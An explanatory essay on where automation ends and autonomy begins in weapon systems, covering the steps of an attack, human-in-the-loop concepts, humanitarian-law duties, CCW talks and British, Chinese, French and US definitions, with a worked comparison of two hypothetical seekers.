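# The boundary between automation and autonomy in weapons, and how far it can be pushed under human control

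## The steps from search to strike and the human decisions among them

The term "autonomous weapon system" most commonly means a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Such weapons predate the debate about them. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends US Navy ships against incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. The international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that armed forces have mostly used such weapons against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places.

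Automation is the broader term, covering any machine that carries out a task a person would otherwise do. Whether autonomy differs from it in kind is disputed, and official definitions conflict. Engineers draw no clear technical line between the two, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on a meeting with specialists in robotics and AI. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a teaching unit by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, goes further and says "automation" would serve as well as "autonomy", since under either name people hand functions over to a machine. It therefore helps to examine the functions in a single attack one at a time.

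Two cases illustrate the steps from search to strike. In the first, a pilot at a ground station flies an armed drone by remote control, sees a vehicle on the screen and fires a missile at it. In the second, a soldier launches a weapon into an area, where it circles until its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, and then dives on it. A target profile is the set of sensor features, such as heat, shape or radar emission, that the weapon treats as marking a target. In this example, the profile describes a type of enemy armoured vehicle. The Israeli Harpy works in much the same way against radars. It searches a predefined area, compares the emissions it detects with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks whatever matches.

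The pilot and the soldier are both operators, people who activate, direct or supervise a weapon. The soldier activates the weapon at launch. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines activation as the point after which the system no longer needs human intervention to select and engage targets. The drone in the first case never reaches that point.

### The steps of an attack

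The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. Soldiers often call this sequence a "kill chain". The Federal Academy for Security Policy's *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* lists the six stages of a common military version: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A slightly finer division shows more clearly where people make decisions.

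Much of the targeting process takes place before either machine leaves the ground. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, which Sari describes in detail, the alliance's political council approves the sets of targets that may be considered. Intelligence staff then locate and describe candidates, each candidate goes through a validation review to check whether it is a lawful military objective, and a commander approves a ranked list. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff apply the same criteria faster and less formally. This process may give the drone pilot one particular vehicle as a target, while it gives the soldier with the released weapon a category of vehicle and an area.

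During the search that follows, the pilot steers the aircraft and points the camera, perhaps with an autopilot holding the route. The released weapon searches by itself within boundaries set before launch, so in this step people decide only the area it searches and how long it may stay there.

Detection means noticing that something stands out from the background, such as a warm shape on a cold road, before anyone knows what it is. Software can help a pilot by drawing a box around the shape on the screen, but a released weapon relies on software alone. Few governments object to machines detecting objects. Sari records that in 2018 the United Kingdom treated detection as something a machine could do without the concerns that selection raises.

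Identification is harder. NATO doctrine calls for "positive identification" before an attack, which means reasonable certainty that the object in view is a valid military objective. A pilot can zoom in, wait, ask an analyst, or watch who climbs out of a vehicle. A released weapon compares its sensor readings with the target profile and registers a match or no match. A match shows that an object resembles a category, and the resemblance may be misleading. In Sari's example, knowing that mobile rocket launchers as a class are lawful targets doesn't establish whether the object under the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

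Tracking keeps the sensor on the vehicle as it moves. Machines have long done this, and CNAS lists it among the functions that the US military has automated, along with cueing possible targets to operators, ranking targets, timing the shot, and terminal guidance, which automatically steers a weapon onto the target in the last part of its flight. A piloted drone can track automatically without changing who decides to fire.

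The two cases differ at selection, which means choosing one option over others. The pilot, or a commander listening in, chooses to attack this vehicle at this moment and could instead leave it alone. In the released weapon, the software commits the weapon to attack as soon as the readings fit the profile, and if several vehicles fit, it may also have to rank them. Sari argues that target selection is never wholly automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, because somebody chose the profile, but nobody chose the specific vehicle.

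Engagement is the use of force. The pilot engages by releasing a missile, which may steer itself over the last stretch towards a target the pilot has already picked, and the other weapon engages by diving.

The last step is to assess whether the strike hit, whether it hit the right target, and whether another is needed. The drone can stay overhead while the pilot checks. The Phalanx performs every step from search through kill assessment without operator input during the engagement. The released weapon has destroyed itself, so someone else must check the result. If nobody does, the soldier who launched it may never learn what it struck.

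The number of automated steps in an attack is a poor guide to who is in charge of it. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium describes a simulated attack on an enemy naval vessel that General David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, presented at the Dubai Airshow in 2019. A satellite picked up the ship, machines passed the data to surveillance aircraft and command posts, and a US destroyer received the task of firing a missile. Nearly everything in the chain ran machine to machine. A human entered only at the last step, but still decided, at least formally, whether to attack the ship.

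### Critical functions, and why navigation is not one of them

The ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" in 2014 for the functions that determine what a weapon attacks. Modern weapons automate flight control, communications, self-diagnosis and much else, and the organisation wanted a name for the few automated functions that raise legal and ethical concern. These are usually selecting and engaging a target. The ICRC's 2019 report uses "select" to cover searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, while other texts list identification separately.

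Take-off, landing and navigation are not among the steps from search to strike. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) covers autonomy for mobility and autonomy for targeting under different headings. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC likewise holds that autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. If the drone in the first case takes off, flies to its station and lands without anyone at the controls, this raises questions about air safety and about whether the drone arrives where its operators sent it, but a person still chose the vehicle that the missile hits.

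Conversely, a weapon bolted to a ship's deck does not navigate, but it can still perform all its critical functions without human help, using quite simple rule-based software.

Movement starts to matter for targeting when a machine moves in order to search, as the weapon circling over its area does. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium says that the "follow me" mode of the Type-X, an Estonian robotic combat vehicle, hands the first step of the targeting cycle to the machine. That seems a stretch, because a vehicle following its unit is not searching for targets.

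### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, processes and acts. With a human in the loop, such as the drone pilot, the weapon cannot attack until that person makes or approves the decision. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but an operator watches and can stop it, as a ship's crew may do with an air-defence gun. With the human out of the loop, no one supervises the weapon after activation. This is true of the released weapon if it has no radio link. If it sent pictures back and the soldier had the means and time to call it off, the soldier would be on the loop.

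These labels are useful but imprecise, because they don't specify which loop they mean. The ICRC's 2019 report observes that a system may have several, with a lower loop for particular functions and a higher one for general goals. The soldier who launches the released weapon is inside the higher loop, having decided to attack armoured vehicles in this area today, but outside the lower one, in which software matches a particular vehicle and strikes it. A government could truthfully say that this weapon has a human in the loop, although the loop that matters in debates about autonomous weapons is normally the individual strike.

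Recent American usage shows how much the meaning of "human in the loop" can vary. Bloomberg News reviewed unpublished targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones in which a human initiates actions. It also discusses possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement for which the older term is "human on the loop". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This need not conflict with the doctrine, because the official was describing current systems. But how much human control the official's statement implies depends largely on which decisions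 count as critical.

### The legal duties and the people who bear them

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under the principle of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the civilian harm would be excessive, and give civilians effective warning unless circumstances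 do not permit it.

All of these duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, addresses key precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC's 2026 paper concludes that commanders and combatants must judge for themselves whether their attacks are lawful. They may use machines for technical tasks, but they remain accountable for the judgement.

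If a bus pulls up beside the vehicle, the expected harm changes, and the drone pilot can hold fire. The soldier using an autonomous weapon has to consider that possibility before launch. Since the user does not know which object will trigger a strike, or when or where, the ICRC argues that the user must be satisfied in advance about every strike that could happen, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. In the ICRC's example of how this can fail, an attacker sets a weapon to strike the repurposed utility trucks that enemy soldiers are driving, while civilians are fleeing in similar trucks. Choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse anyone from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a piloted drone is available and would let someone call off the strike, the law may require its use.

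Sari disputes part of this. The treaty refers to verifying "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean the particular objects to be struck, not their category. An operator cannot finish verifying a vehicle that the weapon has yet to find, so part of the duty must continue after activation. Sari describes verification as gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the object in law and identifying the individual target, and only part of this work can be done before launch.

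Sari has the better case on the wording, but it creates a problem. If part of the duty to verify is still unfulfilled and no person is in contact with the weapon, either the machine does the remaining verification or nobody does. To address this, the ICRC demands limits on target, area and time tight enough that a judgement made at activation still holds when the weapon strikes.

Long before any battle, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The armed drone and the released weapon both need this review, but for the released weapon the reviewers have to anticipate what its sensors and software will do in the conditions where the state expects to use it. The ICRC says this is possible only if the reviewers can understand, predict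 and explain how the weapon works. A later change that alters the weapon's function or effects calls for a fresh review, even if the change is in target selection and comes about through machine learning.

### What depends on the boundary

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its members decide by consensus, so even one government can block what most others want.

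Experts met informally under the convention from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on what they call lethal autonomous weapon systems. A working draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), provided for a human to assess legal obligations, in particular the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The group adopted its final report, which includes a working characterisation of these weapons, by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In November, Anews reported, the convention's review conference told the group to continue through 2027 and 2028 but did not decide whether the result will be legally binding.

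Any treaty on autonomous weapons will apply only to the weapons that fit its definition. The ICRC's 2019 report cites a SIPRI count of 154 existing weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system, so a treaty using that definition would have covered about a third of them. In another 50, software recognised targets and people then decided whether to attack. According to Sari's account of the Geneva talks, some delegations wanted broad wording to close loopholes, while others feared it would cover missiles they already use lawfully.

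In the US Department of Defense, the boundary affects which weapons need senior approval. Under *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, an autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and senior approval again before fielding. Some are exempt, including certain supervised defensive systems. A semi-autonomous weapon, one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, needs neither approval as long as it has no autonomous mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted in July 2026 that an update of the directive was pending.

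A weapon can also become autonomous after it has entered service. The ICRC warned in 2019 that a software upgrade alone might turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon modified in this way must go through the same senior review as a new one, unless an exemption applies.

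## Definitions that depend on what kind of machine it is

Many proposed definitions distinguish autonomous weapons from automated ones by features of the weapon itself, such as whether its software follows fixed rules or adapts, how predictable it is, whether it keeps learning after armed forces have fielded it, or whether it understands what a commander wants. The same weapon can count as autonomous under one of these tests but not another, so its classification can depend on which test a government picks.

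### Automatic, automated and autonomous

The terms "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" mark a rough progression. An automatic device reacts to a trigger in one set way, as a landmine does to a footstep. An automated device runs a longer programme and corrects itself by feedback, like an autopilot holding a heading in a crosswind. An autonomous device does something more, but writers disagree about what.

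NATO distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones by how predictable they are. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quote the alliance's glossary, which defines an automated system as one that follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome. An autonomous system pursues goals using "acquired knowledge", and its course of action is "potentially unpredictable".

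Federico Borsari, of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), draws a similar line. Borsari describes automatic weapons as performing set functions in sequence against chosen categories of target, without being able to depart from them. Autonomous weapons, in contrast, sense their surroundings and adapt, so one input can lead to a range of outputs. Borsari allows for a limited kind of autonomy in air-defence systems and some loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find a target). These remain largely predictable because armed forces use them against narrow sets of targets, mostly in uncluttered places. Borsari does not consider the Harpy, which can search for radars for up to nine hours, fully autonomous, because it cannot learn or alter its own rules and a person sets the search area and radio frequencies in advance.

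"Predictable" can mean that a weapon's reaction to a signal is known in advance, or that the result of launching it is. An engineer who knows the Harpy's library of radar signatures can work out how it will react to any given emission, but the person who launches it cannot predict which radar will be switched on in the area that afternoon or who will be standing beside it. People near the radar depend on this second kind of predictability, which comes as much from the place as from the machine. Borsari concedes that a risk of collateral damage remains.

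"Learning" is just as ambiguous. Engineers can train a neural network (software whose behaviour comes from numerical settings adjusted on examples) and then freeze the settings before delivery. Such a network no longer learns once it is delivered, and it will normally give the same answer to the same image every time. Other networks keep adjusting their settings in the field, so their answers to the same image may change. Borsari, writing around the start of 2024, saw no evidence that anyone was using fully autonomous weapons that keep learning in this way in battle.

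### Internal states and transition rules

Taddeo and Blanchard offer the most careful machine-based definition. They compared twelve official definitions from states and international organisations and found four recurring features: autonomy, the capacity to adapt, human control, and the purpose of use. Their own definition deals with all four.

Under one definition, an autonomous weapon system is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without another agent directly intervening. It may also have some ability to change its own transition rules. People deploy it to exert physical force against an object or a person, and it can identify, select or attack that target without another agent's intervention. They may operate it with or without some form of human control, and may be in, on or out of the loop.

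An internal state is the configuration of the system at a given moment. In a simple seeker, the part of a weapon that senses and steers towards a target, the state might be "searching", "tracking" or "diving", together with the latest estimate of where the target is. A transition rule, *f*, determines the next state, *f*(*s*, *x*), from the present state, *s*, and what the sensor now detects, *x*. A seeker that goes from searching to tracking after three detections in a row changes *s* but not *f*. If it learned in flight, it would replace *f* with a new rule, and the same detection in the same state could then lead to a different next state.

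Only the first ability is required. Taddeo and Blanchard say that both rule-based and learning systems can qualify as autonomous. But they criticise the American and ICRC definitions for leaving out adaptation, because adaptation makes it harder to predict what a weapon will do and to hold anyone responsible for what it does.

This sets a low bar for autonomy, and the definition may not exclude the devices it is meant to. Taddeo and Blanchard class a landmine as automatic because a footstep simply causes it to explode and the mine pursues no goal. But a mine with a timer that disarms it after a month changes its own state without anyone intervening. One can reply that the mine has no goal of its own, but neither does the seeker, whose goal came from its designers. The word "or" also means that, read literally, the definition counts a weapon as an autonomous weapon system even if it only identifies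 targets by itself and then waits for a person to approve each attack.

That result is less odd given that Taddeo and Blanchard treat autonomy and human control as separate questions. They argue that automation makes human intervention unnecessary but does not make human control impossible. A sophisticated weapon may therefore operate under close human control, while a crude one may operate under none. If they are right, knowing that a weapon is autonomous is little help in judging whether a person still determines what it attacks.

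### Why a scale does not supply a threshold

Another response is to measure degrees instead of looking for a line. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published it in 1978 in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The version that later writers usually quote has ten levels.

At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. From level 7 it acts without first consulting the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard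 to the person.

The obvious place to start regulating weapons is between levels 5 and 6, since level 5 is the last at which the machine needs a person's approval to act. But the scale does not measure how much time that person has or what they can see. An operator with ten minutes and a clear picture to decide whether to veto an attack (level 6) may have more control than one who has to approve a strike within three seconds from a blurred image (level 5).

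A single number also hides differences among functions. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers rate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A weapon might then score 10 for tracking and 5 for the choice to fire. Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce a 2018 passage in which the Geneva experts similarly warned against a general threshold based on technical criteria alone, because autonomy is a spectrum, its meaning shifts as technology advances, and the functions of one weapon can differ in how autonomous they are.

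Different scales can also classify the same weapon differently. In written evidence on AI in weapon systems, Breeze (2023) uses five levels, from human operated to highly autonomous, and places the Phalanx among weapons that a human operator controls, below the level of "task autonomy". On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the Phalanx is at level 6 or above because it can carry out a whole engagement without operator input. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is still no accepted benchmark for determining objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

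A rule is still possible. Speed is also a continuous quantity, and governments set speed limits by considering what happens to pedestrians at different speeds. A scale of automation can rank weapons, but the ranking doesn't determine where on the scale the law should step in. That requires a judgement about acceptable risk and about who ought to decide.

### Britain: from understanding intent to human involvement

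The most demanding test any government has adopted is whether a system can understand. The 2017 edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In 2016, British diplomats had told the Geneva talks that such a system would grasp what a commander intends to do "and perhaps more importantly why". Canada's defence department used milder wording in 2018, referring to a system's understanding of the world, itself and the situation.

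Because the threshold was so high, the British promise restricted little. Christian Enemark told a House of Lords inquiry, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, that the definition seemed to cover only weapons under the overall control of a highly sophisticated future AI. Taddeo and Blanchard thought in 2022 that AI systems lacked the necessary cognitive capabilities and were very unlikely to gain them. That forecast looks less secure now that AI agents can work from loosely worded instructions. There is no agreed test for whether these agents understand their instructions, so an arms inspector would find it hard to use a boundary that depends on the answer.

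The ministry was inconsistent even at the time. In its 2018 concept note on human-machine teaming, it said there was "no clear, definable and universally agreed boundary" between automation and autonomy.

Britain has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine. Its successor, *UK Air Power* (2022), softened the definition, according to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026). The more important change came in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which shifted the test from the machine's mental abilities to the human role. It does not rule out AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". In 2024 the UK government told the United Nations that by "fully autonomous" it meant weapons operating without such involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability.

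How much involvement is appropriate remains open. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, welcomed the recognition that lines need drawing. But it complained in *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* that the policy omits both control over how long and over what area a weapon operates and human understanding of its target profiles. In oral evidence to a House of Lords committee, a witness described the government as something of an international outlier on defining these weapons, but thought the new phrase might gain some support abroad.

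The vagueness began to matter in 2026. In April the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the ministry explicitly ruled out autonomous capabilities operating without context-appropriate human involvement (Pollard, 2026, *Armed Forces*). A month later the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining whether humans must always choose the targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but that commanders also need the ability to "take the human out of the loop when required". He said that some British missiles already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them", and that all this fitted existing policy.

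Carns's proposal may well fit the 2022 policy, whose wording supports two readings. If launching a missile into a well-chosen area is enough human involvement for that context, the policy permits a weapon that finds its own target and needs no formal change. If the policy requires a person to choose each target, Carns was proposing to abandon it.

Officials have not settled the matter in public. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, promises clear policy frameworks on the responsible use of AI. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, Pollard has also told Parliament that Britain joined the consensus on preparing a United Nations instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and repeated that people must be involved when weapons detect, select and engage targets. Nine years ago, the ministry used a definition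 that no existing weapon met. Its review of regulations for uncrewed systems now uses a far looser one. techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026) quotes it as covering anything that can "sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making". This includes machines with no weapon, and might include a drone that lands itself.

### China and France: learning, irreversibility and degrees of autonomy

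China's position paper of April 2018 lists five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon system:

- a payload sufficient to kill
- no human intervention or control during the entire process of carrying out a task
- no way of terminating the device once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that it can learn through interaction with its environment and expand its capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations"

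If a weapon must have all five characteristics, hardly any weapon qualifies, and a manufacturer could exclude one by adding a stop button. The fourth characteristic is also strange in a proposal for new law, because humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria technologically and logically implausible. In 2011, China's People's Liberation Army had described such a weapon much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

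In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable categories. Unacceptable weapons have the same five characteristics as in its 2018 paper. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, a person can suspend them, and their users can comply with humanitarian law. Manuela Tudosia, in the magazine European Security & Defence, observes that the first category is so narrow that hardly any weapon could be designed to fit it, which leaves the second very wide. The split improved on the 2018 paper by making human control a criterion for the weapons China regards as lawful, but it gives little guidance on how much control is enough.

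France started with a similar definition. Its 2016 working paper described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems that "do not currently exist", with no communication or control link to the military chain of command. They would probably learn for themselves, and could select targets independently of criteria that programmers had set beforehand. France imagined these weapons selecting targets in full compliance with humanitarian law, but also concluded that they would be unpredictable, so it is hard to see how a commander could be confident that they would comply.

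By 2021 France distinguished between fully and partially autonomous systems. It wanted to prohibit fully autonomous systems, which could set their own objectives, or change their rules or mission without human validation, outside any chain of command. Partially autonomous systems could identify, classify and engage targets by themselves within a framework that commanders had set after assessing the situation. In 2022 France joined Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Norway in proposing a common position along these lines, which would ban some weapons and regulate the rest.

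The French labels can mislead readers who know the American ones. A weapon that searches a defined area and strikes whatever matches its target profile is "partially autonomous" in French usage, because people set its mission and rules. Under American policy it would be autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, because no operator selected the target.

Neither China nor France blocked the consensus in Geneva in September 2026. The working characterisation adopted there, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, concerns identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. It requires neither learning nor irreversibility. Both governments can accept it as a basis for negotiation and still use their own categories to decide what to prohibit.

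### Two seekers that strike the same objects

To see what the machine-based tests capture, suppose engineers build two versions of the released weapon from the earlier comparison, which has a profile of an enemy armoured vehicle. Both versions have the same airframe, heat camera and warhead, keep radio silence, and search the same area under the same time limit.

The first seeker uses hand-written rules. The warm shape must be between six and eight metres long, its hottest part must lie in the rear third, and something must project above the middle. If all three conditions hold over several images in a row, the weapon dives. The second seeker uses a neural network trained on thousands of labelled heat images. It gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and the weapon dives when the score stays above 0.9. The engineers freeze the network before delivery. In trials with 200 enemy vehicles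 and 1,800 civilian ones, both seekers attack every enemy vehicle and no civilian ones.

The definitions sort the pair as follows.

| Definition | Hand-written rules | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| NATO glossary | Automated | Arguably autonomous, given its "acquired knowledge" |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| British doctrine, 2017 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Chinese characteristics, 2018 | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
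| French categories, 2021 | Partially autonomous | Partially autonomous |
| United States directive | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Only NATO's wording separates the two. It reflects a real difference in how people can discover mistakes. An engineer can read the three rules and see that a seven-metre bus with a rear engine and a cooling unit on the roof would satisfy them all, even if no such bus appeared in the trials. Nobody can read the network this way. It may have learned to rely on something irrelevant, such as the warm tracks that enemy vehicles happened to leave in the training images, and engineers can discover this only by running new tests to look for failures. Repairs differ as well. An engineer can usually trace the effects of changing one written rule, while retraining a network may alter its response to objects unrelated to the fault.

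The trials provide the same evidence about both. If a seeker makes no mistake in 1,800 independent trials, its true rate of mistaken attacks could be as high as about 1 in 600, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That limit holds only if the civilian vehicles in the trials resemble those in the area where soldiers use the weapon, so it is of little use if refugees are driving through the area in buses.

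The method of recognition matters to the passengers on the bus only through its results. The network might have learned to tell a bus from an armoured vehicle better than the readable seeker's three crude rules can, which would make it the safer weapon despite being harder to inspect. With either weapon, nobody looks at the vehicle before the strike, and nobody can call the weapon back. The passengers' chances depend on how often the seeker makes mistakes in that place, whether commanders knew that civilians might come through, and how long the weapon stays active.

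The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) makes a similar point with thermostats. A simple one holds an office at 72°F, while a more advanced one learns how warm its user feels and adjusts the temperature. If the user wears a thick sweater on the day a colleague with a medical condition visits, the learning thermostat may chill the room and make the colleague ill. Wood argues that the user controls both devices and is at fault for not thinking of the visitor. The comparison works for the two frozen seekers, but it slightly understates the soldier's difficulty. The thermostat's user knows who is visiting, but a soldier may not know who will drive into a search area an hour after launch.

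Suppose a third seeker continues to train itself in flight. By the time it strikes, its target profile may no longer be the one that reviewers tested and the soldier had in mind at activation. Taddeo and Blanchard quote the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research as saying that a system that keeps learning "is not the same system it was when deployed". Learning after activation directly undermines human control, because a judgement made at launch cannot cover a profile that did not yet exist. It therefore deserves its own rule. How engineers produced a fixed profile also matters, but mainly to the people who test and review the weapon.

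### Lundgren and Wood's objections and their alternative

In a November 2026 draft, Lundgren and Wood argue that an engineer's definition has to be useful, and that for an artefact like a weapon, usefulness matters more than capturing a true essence. A base definition should also be neutral, they say. It should not settle later debates in advance, guarantee that the thing it defines doesn't exist, or tie the technology to a single use.

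The British doctrine of 2017 fails on the second count. Lundgren and Wood think it served a political aim by letting the government reject autonomous weapons while defining them so narrowly that the rejection applied to no weapon in service. The same complaint applies to France's 2016 paper, which included the weapons' non-existence in its characterisation of them. A government can have good reason to ban a weapon before anyone builds it, as states did with blinding lasers, but it should not present such a ban as if it dealt with the weapons that armed forces already use or are about to buy.

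A definition can also make all autonomous weapons unlawful. If a weapon must learn in the field to count as autonomous, armed forces almost certainly cannot test it adequately, and without adequate testing a state cannot show that its use would be lawful. The definition would then settle the debate about whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law. Lundgren and Wood make this criticism of Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which they think no weapon could lawfully meet.

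The objection goes too far as a criticism of that definition. Taddeo and Blanchard require a weapon to change its internal states, which any seeker does when it switches from searching to tracking, and they make changes to the transition rules optional. But they encouraged the misreading by giving a neural network's weights as an example of an internal state, because a network whose weights change in use is learning. The objection is much stronger against China's fifth characteristic, which includes learning beyond human expectations.

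Other criticisms in the draft are more practical. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition refers to the purpose of deployment, so it would exclude an armed autonomous drone on a pure reconnaissance flight but include the same drone if commanders switched the mission to attack. Restricting the term to physical force leaves out electronic and cyber attack. A definition based on what a system "is able" to do could exempt a weapon whose targeting software is temporarily broken.

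The usual defence of a narrow definition is that the common, broad one also covers landmines, decades-old anti-radiation missiles and the guns that protect ships, so states that rely on such weapons will resist any strict rule. Lundgren and Wood accept much of this argument. They add that the broad definition, read without common sense, also covers combat dogs and perhaps even a chatbot that picks out foreign citizens online and sends them propaganda.

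Their solution is to keep the broad definition as a base and add qualifiers to it. The base covers machine-based weapon systems that, when working properly and once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes the dogs, and "when working properly" closes the loophole for broken weapons. Anyone who needs a more specific definition then states which functions are autonomous and to what level, whether the designers meant the weapon to kill, and whether it targets people or objects. Further qualifiers cover mobility, swarming, explosive or other physical effects, and electronic, cyber or information warfare. A negotiator worried about self-learning weapons could add self-learning as a qualifier and propose a ban on those weapons alone, without first persuading everyone that "autonomous" means self-learning.

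This is a sensible way to prevent misunderstandings. It also makes the two seekers easier to discuss, because both fall under the base definition and a qualifier can record that one of them uses a trained network. A treaty could cover old and simple weapons without treating them all alike. But negotiators would still have to agree which combinations to prohibit, and if they used the qualifier "autonomy of level *n*", they would again have to decide where on the scale a rule should begin. Governments could also choose qualifiers that exempt their own arsenals. Lundgren and Wood ask participants to be open about their political aims, which arms negotiators may be reluctant to do.

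The list also has no qualifier for how large an area the user lets the weapon search, how long it stays active, or whether anyone can stop it. Most of its qualifiers describe the weapon or its target. Lundgren and Wood say that others may add terms as needed. For the people on the bus, the first terms to add would be those covering search area, duration and the ability to stop the weapon.

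## The United States test of selecting and engaging targets

American policy classifies a weapon by what it can do without a person, regardless of the technology inside it. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under both versions, the hand-written seeker and the trained network in the earlier comparison fall into the same category. In the 2023 version, a weapon's use of AI only adds requirements. The weapon must pass tests of the AI's robustness and conform to the department's ethical principles for AI.

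The directive covers missiles and guns, as well as non-lethal and non-physical force such as some forms of electronic attack. It leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, mines, and munitions that an operator guides manually by wire or laser.

### What the definitions require

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets ..." from its operator. A subtype, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, is "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

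The test depends mostly on the meaning of "select". The 2023 directive defines target selection as the "identification" of a target or specific group of targets for engagement. The department's 2012 version defined it as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged". The older word describes a decision, while the newer one is closer to recognition. This causes a difficulty, because a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets and point them out to an operator. If identifying a target were the same as selecting it, such a weapon would be autonomous. The words "for engagement" keep the two categories separate, since software that draws a box around a vehicle identifies it without committing anyone to attacking it. The change in wording was probably a matter of drafting. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told reporters at the time that it was "not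 a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported.

The glossary does not define "engage", but it describes an "unintended engagement" as a use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Engaging a target therefore means using force against it, not just pointing a sensor at it.

"Once activated" is also undefined. For a missile, activation most naturally means the launch. For a gun on a ship, it is when the crew switches to automatic mode, which may be hours before anything comes into range. The definition does not limit that interval. A separate rule requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator for more input.

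"Without further intervention" means that the weapon needs no more help from a person, even if help is available. A sailor who could press a stop button but doesn't has not intervened, so a supervised weapon counts as autonomous. A weapon that waits for a person to choose each target still needs help, so it does not count as autonomous, even if it does the rest alone.

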